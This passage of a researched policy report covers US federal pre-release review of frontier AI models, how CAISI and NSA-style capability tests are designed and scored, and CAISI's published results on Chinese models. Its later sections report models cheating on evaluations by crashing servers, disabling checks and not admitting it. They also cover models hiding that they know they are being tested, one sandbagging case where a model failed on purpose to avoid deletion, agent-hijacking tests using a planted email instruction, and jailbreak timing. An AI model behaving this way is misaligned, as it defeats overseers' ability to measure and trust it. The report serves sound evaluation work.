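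The dispute was therefore about safeguards, while designation under EO 14409 depends on capability. A developer could complete the review, know exactly where its model stands against the NSA's threshold, and still have to withdraw the model a few days after release because someone found a way around its safeguards.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch on June 26. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick two days earlier, according to AP. When Altman announced the limited preview, he called it "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone that day.

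OpenAI said GPT-5.6 was its strongest model for cybersecurity but did not reach the company's own "critical" level of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI said its tests couldn't capture every way people might use the model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

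OpenAI also objected to the arrangement, writing that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. It still agreed to it because it thought doing so was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, in a passage that the Center for American Progress quotes. The process has no approval step, so the phrase may have been only a journalist's shorthand, but OpenAI had itself tied the wider release to its work with the administration.

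### The government's other levers

Export controls proved powerful despite their weak legal basis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, 11 days after the first letter. The government lifted the controls a week later. Because a model can lose its lead in a few months, a developer may prefer negotiating to waiting for a judge.

The government is also a large customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms prohibiting the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, but the litigation continued in late June. The dispute was not about model testing,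 but other developers with Pentagon contracts could see what they might lose in a quarrel with the administration.

Criminal investigations are a third possibility, since section 4 of EO 14409 makes AI-enabled hacking a priority for prosecutors. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by AI agents, which affected three companies in Anthropic's case and the AI company Hugging Face in OpenAI's (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Accidents like these are hard to prosecute because the laws usually require intent, but an investigation can be expensive and embarrassing even if it ends without charges.

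The stock market adds to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both exploring public share offerings in June. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI+* (2026), because investors may value AI companies less if the government can delay their best products. Investors also dislike surprises, so a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to get the government's agreement before a launch.

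### Cooperation or pressure?

There is good evidence that developers want some form of federal testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed up for it in 2024, when nobody was threatening their products. In early May 2026, a month before the export controls, sources at top AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House's new effort. Companies also sent edits to a draft of the August framework, so they had at least some influence on its terms.

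Developers have their own reasons to take part. Government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company can't easily learn, and a developer that has submitted its model is in a better position if something goes wrong. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Anthropic goes further, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. It repeated its support for such a power in its June 12 statement, even while objecting to how the government had acted.

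Critics from several political camps see federal review as a licensing system without a law behind it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says its writer predicted this when Trump signed the order, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Trahan, a Democrat, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who gets the newest model. David Sacks, who had reportedly delayed the order in May, warned that restricting access to advanced models departed from Trump's strategy.

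The Center for American Progress made the strongest claim, that the program is voluntary in name only because the administration punishes companies that don't comply. The Fable case doesn't quite fit that claim, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and there is no public evidence that it had refused a request to delay. The case shows that taking part doesn't protect developers, which may worry them more.

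Much of the disagreement over whether review is voluntary comes from treating testing and release as a single choice. Developers seem to submit their models for testing fairly willingly, and did so long before the government used export controls against them. They have much less freedom over when and to whom they release a model. OpenAI publicly disliked the limits on GPT-5.6 but accepted them two weeks after the government had effectively shut down a product from its competitor Anthropic. No law prevented OpenAI from refusing, and it may have had other reasons to accept, but it is hard to believe that the Anthropic case didn't affect its decision.

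Courts would probably block a formal permit system with no basis in statute, as a writer at Just Security argued. But the government can get much the same result through letters and requests, either before a court has time to act or without issuing an order that anyone could challenge.

June 2026 may have been an exception, since the framework didn't exist yet and officials were improvising. OpenAI described its limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process". A settled procedure could make the government more predictable and so give developers a more real choice about whether to take part. Companies that have never seen the framework don't get this benefit, and Semafor reported industry concerns that these companies may not take part because they know too little about it.

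### Later models and refusals

There is no public list of the models that have gone through review since August. Altman discussed OpenAI's upcoming models at the White House in late July, according to Rozen, but that doesn't show the NSA later tested them. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

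No developer is publicly known to have refused a review outright, either. The nearest known case is Meta's absence in June, which could have been a delay in negotiations. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a developer that declined a review, released a strong model on its own schedule and suffered no consequences. The lack of a public case could mean that companies are content to take part, or that none wants to be the first to risk refusing.

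## How are the tests designed and scored?

The NSA keeps its tests secret, but NIST and CAISI have published a good deal about their methods. Their documents show roughly how a federal evaluation works and how it can go wrong.

The main guide is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents in three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. CAISI released it as a draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide draws on CAISI's experience testing frontier models with leading American developers. In July, the United States and its nine partners in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a companion guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language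 Models* (2026), which covers elicitation in more detail. Agents are outside the companion guide's formal scope, although much of its advice applies to them too.

Both guides are voluntary, and the NSA may do some things differently. But its testers face the same practical problems, so their procedure is probably similar.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI model, how, and against whom. Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a new model could help a small criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers. The gang has one member who can program, no help from inside the hospital, and $5,000 to spend on computing.

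The testers then have to define the ability they want to measure more precisely than "good at hacking". They might define it as getting from one infected office computer to the server with the patient records, without advice from an expert. The International Network recommends stating what a definition leaves out and measuring the parts of the ability separately. Here the parts could be finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it, and moving from one machine to the next. A model that fails only at the last part gets the same overall score as one that fails at everything, but it is much closer to being dangerous.

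Testers often use existing benchmarks. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes three that CAISI has run:

- **Cybench** has 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the model must find a hidden flag.
- **CVE-Bench** asks the model to exploit a known software flaw and prove it by causing a particular effect on a server. CAISI's analysis covered 15 tasks from its own version, which includes some private ones.
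- **SWE-bench Verified** asks the model to fix real bugs in open-source software. CAISI's runs covered 498 of them.

None of these benchmarks closely matches the hospital attack. CVE-Bench comes closest to the exploit-writing part, while SWE-bench Verified measures programming skill that a defender needs at least as much as an attacker. The testers would have to explain why a high score on either one is evidence about the risk to hospitals.

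Benchmarks also need tasks of the right difficulty. If nearly every recent model scores above 95%, the benchmark is "saturated" and can't distinguish between strong models. A low score is hard to interpret without a comparison. A score of 10% might be alarming if experienced human hackers score 8%, but reassuring if they score 90%.

When no benchmark fits, an agency has to build a test. On August 7, NIST (2026) announced a draft framework for this called TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The framework gives a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organization's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). It covers all types of AI systems, so it is probably too general to help much with designing a hacking benchmark.

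### Getting the model to do its best

Models often perform below their ability under default settings. During elicitation, testers try to improve performance by rewriting instructions that confuse the model, giving it better tools, and increasing its reasoning effort (how much it thinks before answering).

If testers keep adjusting the setup until the model does well on the tasks they plan to report, part of the improvement will come from quirks of those tasks. The International Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation and recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. With 200 tasks, testers might use 4 to explore how the model behaves, 146 to tune the setup, and the last 50 only for the final score. The network treats these proportions as a rule of thumb, since a team with thousands of tasks doesn't need to spend three quarters of them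 on tuning.

Testers must also choose a budget for each attempt, and the threat model can help. If they stop each attempt at $20, they may conclude that the model can't break into the hospital, when a gang with $5,000 would have let it run for longer. The network's guide cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. But 50 tasks with ten attempts each make 500 attempts, so with a limit of $200 per attempt, testing one model once could cost $100,000, or 1% of CAISI's maximum annual budget.

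Running cybersecurity evaluations without a model's cyber safeguards is standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers should record when safeguards are off, because the score then reflects the capabilities available to someone who steals or successfully jailbreaks the model, which are greater than those available to an ordinary customer.

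A harder choice is whether to test every model the same way. Identical prompts can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The network keeps the scoring the same for every model but lets the prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. That seems right for a threshold like the NSA's, because attackers will use whatever prompt works best.

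### Running the model as an agent

A hacking test needs a program, called a scaffold, to connect the model to a sandbox, which is an isolated set of computers. The model reads its instructions and writes a command. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. CAISI runs its evaluations with Inspect, an open-source framework that also records each step.

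Good testers start with a few short runs to catch mistakes before they spend much money. For example, the company that hosts a model may run it in a compressed form or with a faulty configuration, which makes it less capable without any error message. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps.

The sandbox needs testing as well. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of test runs, after agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations acted against real people. Cutting off the internet completely would be safer, but real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is.

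*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators usually reach a model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers. This works for testing the version the developer supplies, but it shows very little about how the company's staff use its models internally or whether its monitoring would catch an agent that misbehaved.

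### Grading

Tasks with a flag are easy to grade, but open-ended ones are harder. If the model must write a plan for attacking the hospital, a correct plan can take many forms, and having experts read hundreds of them is slow. Evaluators therefore often use another language model as a judge, with a detailed scoring guide. They should compare its grades with human grades on a sample, and they can use several judges to see how often the judges agree.

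The way testers combine repeated attempts can matter more than the choice of judge. Imagine that model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance on every task each time it tries. Both average 50%. But if a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, A stays at 50% and B rises to

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%

B is far more dangerous when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but the two are about equally dangerous when the attacker gets only one chance before being detected. The report should therefore choose which score to use based on the threat model. An average score also doesn't show how reliable an AI agent is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to NIST's draft guide with its researchers' own findings on agent reliability.

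### How large is the error?

In February 2026 CAISI and another NIST laboratory published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). The report separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the much larger population of similar questions. It explains that the two need different calculations because generalized accuracy has an extra source of error, since the testers might have happened to pick unusually easy or hard questions.

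An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model attempts 50 hacking tasks ten times each, with these results:

| Number of tasks | Successes on each | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 of 10 | 180 |
| 15 | 5 of 10 | 75 |
| 15 | 1 of 10 | 15 |
| **50** | | **270 of 500** |

The mean score is 54%. For these 50 tasks, the only error comes from luck in the attempts. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of ten attempts at a task, the variance of that share is about *p*(1 − *p*)/9. This gives 0.01 for each of the 35 tasks at 90% or 10%, and 0.028 for each of the 15 tasks at 50%. The variances add up to 0.767, so the standard error of the mean is

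√0.767 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.0175, or 1.75 percentage points

For tasks of this kind in general, what matters is how much the scores differ from task to task. Their standard deviation is 33.6 points, so the standard error is

33.6 ÷ √50 ≈ 4.75 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean:

| | These 50 tasks | Tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard error** | 1.75 points | 4.75 points |
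| **95% confidence interval** | 50.6% to 57.4% | 44.7% to 63.3% |

Suppose the threshold for a covered model is 50%. The testers can be fairly confident that the model is above it on this fixed set of tasks. The evidence is much weaker if the threshold is meant to represent hacking ability more broadly. Without other information, there is roughly a one in five chance that the model's true average on tasks of this kind is below 50%. If the testers wrote 50 new tasks in the same way, the model would have more than a one in four chance of scoring below the threshold on them.

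The developer of such a model could reasonably object to designation, and the developer of a model at 46% would have been lucky to avoid it. Officials should use the wider interval because they care about attacks on real networks, which no test set includes. A fixed test still has the advantage of giving a definite answer. One compromise would be to treat any model whose interval includes the threshold as borderline and test it further.

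Even unlimited attempts at the same tasks would cut the margin of error for tasks in general only from 9.3 points to about 8.6. Spreading the same 500 runs over 500 different tasks, one attempt each, would cut it to about 4.4, but a good hacking task takes an expert a long time to write, while another attempt needs only more computing. With only 15 tasks, the number from CVE-Bench in CAISI's analysis, the same spread of scores would give a margin of about 17 points.

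NIST also proposes a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance *p* of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

If a model's ability equals a test item's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%, and if its ability is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%. When many models have taken the same test, this method can estimate the abilities and difficulties together and often gives a narrower margin of error. It also needs more assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed, but it provides some ways to check them.

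NIST tried it on the results of 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks. On a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Testers who label some hacking tasks "expert level" and base a threshold on them could also be misjudging how hard those tasks are for models. On another benchmark, the models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions, but their results on repeated attempts at the same question were more consistent in one group, much like the difference between models A and B above.

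Statistics can't show that the tasks measure the right thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a model that passes 430 of 500 questions. More questions and better estimates reduce the error on questions of that kind, but they can't establish that the model has strong reasoning ability. Likewise, a very precise score on competition puzzles could be a poor guide to what happens in a hospital network.

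### Writing the report

A useful report gives the margin of error along with the score, and states the model version, the host, the budget, and whether safeguards were on. It should also include settings the testers tried and dropped. Otherwise readers can't tell a result that came on the first attempt from one that took 40. The testers should keep complete logs of the model's work and of the judge's grading, so that someone else can check both.

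The International Network describes preregistration as best practice. Testers write down their experiments, and even a draft of the report, and get them approved before they receive the model. In a government agency, this could protect staff as well as the science, because an official who wanted to drop an embarrassing test would have to explain why it was in the approved plan.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) states that organizations increasingly rely on evaluation results for third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. Some people who use the results will not be specialists, and an insurer who sees "54%" will probably not ask whether it means benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

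### Uplift studies

Benchmarks measure what a model can do when specialists operate it, while uplift studies measure how much it helps the people described in the threat model. On November 24, 2026, CAISI published a draft guide to uplift studies, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22, 2027, so a final version is unlikely before spring.

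The strongest design for an uplift study is a randomized controlled trial, like those for new drugs. Researchers recruit volunteers who resemble the attackers in the threat model and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. They don't let volunteers choose, because people who choose to use AI may already be better with computers.

The control group is hard to set up. It usually works with ordinary tools such as internet search, but search engines now give AI-written answers, and volunteers at home can open a chatbot in another window. If some of them do, the study will underestimate the uplift. Comparing a new model with no AI at all measures the total effect of AI. A decision about one release depends mostly on a different comparison, with last year's best public model, which measures what the release would add.

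Choosing an outcome to measure is hardest for biology and chemistry, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a nerve agent. They can use a harmless task that needs similar skills, or ask for a written plan and have experts grade it. A written plan is cheaper and safer, but it misses much of the practical laboratory skill without which beginners fail. Time to completion is also worth measuring, because a model might save an expert three months without changing the success rate.

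Uplift studies also need many people. In the hacking exercise described near the start of this report, 10 of 50 volunteers succeeded without the model and 25 of 50 with it, an uplift of 30 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.091

The 95% interval runs from about 12 to 48 points, so the problem could be modest or very serious. Halving the margin would take about 400 volunteers instead of 100. A study of that size would be very hard to finish in the 30 days that EO 14409 allows for early access, so uplift studies will probably remain more useful for checking what benchmark scores mean than for deciding on individual releases.

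### Testing safeguards and agents

Testers can score safeguards by the share of attempts that get past them, or by how long skilled testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method that works across many dangerous requests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's AISI found that this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, an improvement of about 40 times, though every system it tested was still vulnerable.

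The time testers take to get past a model's safeguards is a sensible measure because it relates to the effort an attacker would need, but it depends heavily on who does the testing. An attack that takes a government team six hours might take an amateur six weeks, or anyone ten minutes once somebody posts the method online. Testers should also send the model harmless requests, since a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score for security.

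Agent-hijacking tests pair an ordinary job with a planted instruction. For example, an agent has to summarize 20 emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward a confidential file. The tester records whether the file left the system and whether the agent finished the summary. If the agent forwards the file in 5 of 500 trials, the attack has a 1% success rate. Even at that rate, an attacker who sends the email to 10,000 such agents could expect about 100 files.

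Testers need to agree on what they are counting before they can compare results. On November 9, NIST published a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments due by December 18. According to NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. An attack that requires knowing the agent's private instructions is less worrying than one that anyone with an email account can carry out.

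### Models that cheat

In late 2025, CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating, meaning solutions that exploit a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe models that looked up answers on the internet and models that fooled the automatic grader. On CVE-Bench, for instance, some crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

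Successful cheating was rare on most tests. It occurred in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that models cheated by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of logs and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess at least one flag, but no guess was right.

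Even 4.8% can change the result when a score is close to the threshold. In the worked example, 4.8% is 24 of the 500 runs, and counting them as failures lowers the model's score from 54% to 49.2%, just below the threshold. The model might still be able to reach the threshold, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Crashing a hospital's server would also be a real attack, even if the test counted it as a wrong answer.

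Evidence from outside CAISI suggests that the problem can be larger. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* reports that models' scores fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmark answers. It also describes an experiment with impossible tasks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

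Britain's AISI found no such trend between capability and cheating in its own cyber tests, though every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. It suspects that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

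Hamin and Edelman propose closing loopholes in the tasks, giving models clear rules, and agreeing on which tools each benchmark allows. They also recommend reading the transcripts, which is too much work for people alone. CAISI gives each transcript to several AI reviewers, along with a list of known tricks and the intended solution. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and that the published figures include cases averaging 5 or more. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating. CAISI has since contributed, with AISI and other evaluators, to a paper on building transcript review tools, according to NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

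This system catches known tricks well but is less reliable against new ones, and its reviewers are themselves AI models. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results. It believes no cheating has inflated those results but acknowledges that these methods may become less effective as models improve.

### Weak elicitation

A failed test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out, and the score alone doesn't show which. The risk of confusing the two is greatest for an office with little money and a deadline, because the easiest ways to save money and time are to make fewer attempts and shorten the runs.

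The International Network proposes that testers experiment systematically on the tuning tasks and record each change and its effect. Testers can also plot the score against the budget. If the score rises from 30% to 42% to 54% each time they double the budget, they should report 54% as a minimum, because the next doubling would probably raise it again. If it has stayed at 54% for the last three doublings, they have much stronger evidence that the model has reached its limit with those tools.

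### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen a test's questions during training may remember the answers. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and people post public benchmarks and their solutions online.

The main remedy is to keep the questions private, as CAISI does with part of CVE-Bench and Scale does with DualChem. NIST took this further with AITE, a program it announced on July 27, 2026. Researchers contribute new datasets that AI developers can't see, and NIST tests leading models on them and reports how the models compare, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

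Testers can check for memorization by comparing a model's scores on public and private tasks of similar difficulty. A model that solves 70% of the public tasks and 45% of the private ones has probably seen some of the answers. The NSA's classified benchmark should be well protected against memorization, unless testers send its questions to a developer's servers.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use, and evaluators may not be able to tell. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-deployment tests, that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

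Models don't always disclose that they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed this more often (in 11% of interactions).

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a small November experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The writer called the work very tentative. It fits with Hobbhahn's (2025) talk, *Eval Awareness is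 Becoming a Problem*, which reported that models do more covert harm when researchers reduce their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increase it.

Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, while EO 14409's benchmark measures what they can do. A model on its best behavior could still show its full hacking ability if testers ask for it. The worry for a capability test is sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the right answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This case shows that sandbagging is possible, but it is weak evidence that models do it often. Sandbagging would matter most in tests where a secret threshold triggers restrictions.

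The simplest remedy is to report any suspicion of being tested that a model expresses, but a model that expresses none may still suspect a test. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding what they know about a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, wants developers to measure how much awareness changes a model's behavior, and in which direction. Anthropic had reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, but gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer than it was.

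Testers could measure this by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, or by making the tasks more realistic. They could also look for suspicion in a model's internal workings, as Anthropic did, or train the model further on similar tasks to bring out any hidden ability. The last two methods need deeper access than an ordinary API connection, so CAISI and the NSA would have to negotiate for it with each developer.

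## What have published federal evaluations found?

Most of CAISI's published evaluations are of Chinese open-weight models, which it has found to be several months behind the best American ones. It put the gap at about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and about six months for GLM-5.2 that summer, though GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in hacking ability. The reports also score closed American models, the main target of EO 14409, for comparison. Those scores are some of the best public evidence from the government of how well the closed models can hack.

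### American models

In late 2024, CAISI (then the AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results. Both models are now far too old for these results to reveal much about current risks. In 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix security weaknesses in their systems, as part of the collaboration with American developers that NIST traces to the AI Action Plan. This kind of work may do more good than a score because the developer can fix what the testers find, but it provides little information about how dangerous a model is.

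CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, when only about five reports were public: the two from 2024 and three on Chinese models. It's unclear whether a report on three models counts as one evaluation or three, but most of the work was private either way.

Developers sometimes describe the government's tests of their models, as Anthropic did when it reported CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's account is weak evidence because a company chooses which findings to repeat, and praise without a number can't be compared with other results.

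### Six reports on Chinese models

CAISI has continued to publish on Chinese models, even after the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing model reviews.

| Published | Models | Level compared with American models |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
| December 12, 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and programming |
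| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older |
| July 17, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, 6 months older; in hacking, to Opus 4.6, 4 months older |
| July 23, 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (joint test with Britain) | Well below the best American models in hacking, but above GLM-5.2 |
| September 17, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | The most capable open-weight model in hacking so far |

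The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, had the widest scope. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The performance gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

Ten weeks later, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking beside several of the same models. These are some of the scores, in percent of tasks solved:

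| | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CVE-Bench** (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| **Cybench** (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| **SWE-bench Verified** (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| **GPQA** (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| **SMT 2025** (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

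Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests and well below it in hacking. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That fits the Cybench results, where the two models tied, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench. Some of that gain could be due to chance, because CVE-Bench has few tasks.

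### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows the results that separate the models most clearly, along with two where they are close:

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| **PortBench** (programming, private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
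| **SWE-bench Verified** (programming, public) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| **ARC-AGI-2** (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | none | 46% |
| **PUMaC 2024** (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| **Overall score** | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems. DeepSeek's score of 32% is an estimate from a subset of them. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language.

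On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, its model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The estimated lag therefore differed by six months depending on the tests, so a reported lag means very little unless readers know which tests it is based on.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

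CAISI first gives each model one overall score, using the simple version of the ability-and-difficulty formula in NIST's statistical guide. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were better by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds would be 14 to 1, and it would solve the task about 93% of the time.

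CAISI then plots the scores against release dates and fits one straight line for each country. It uses only models that beat every earlier model from their own country, so a weak release doesn't lower the line. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is roughly how long ago the best American models scored as well as the best Chinese models do now. In the May report, the lag was about eight months.

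Sampling error has little effect on this estimate. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April 2026, the American frontier gained about 57 points a month. The margin of error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress at that rate.

The assumptions matter much more.

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but was 39 points behind it in hacking. The eight-month lag is a single figure that averages these very different gaps, and a security official should care mostly about hacking.

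Each of the five fields counted for a fifth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's score, and the model did badly in abstract reasoning. Two months later, the benchmarks listed for GLM-5.2 included no test of abstract reasoning. The shorter lag for GLM-5.2 could therefore come partly from the change in tests, and the two figures don't prove that China caught up by two months in that time.

A straight line shows progress as steady, so it smooths out sudden jumps. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. After a jump like that, a Chinese model can match an American model only four months old and still be much weaker than the newest one.

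In the May report, CAISI compared the most capable publicly released models from each country. Developers also have unreleased models, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so the true lead of American laboratories could be longer than the published lag. That possibility matters less to a hospital, which has to worry about the models attackers can get.

### How close are Chinese models in hacking?

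Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI judged in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February.

UK AISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on its narrower hacking tasks, though on its other tests the closest match was Opus 4.5, from November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute put the gap between leading open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI and UK AISI work together, so their findings aren't fully independent. But because UK AISI made both of its estimates for the same kind of ability, they are better evidence of a shrinking gap than CAISI's two lag figures.

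Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2 came out, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it before its weights were due to become public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests.

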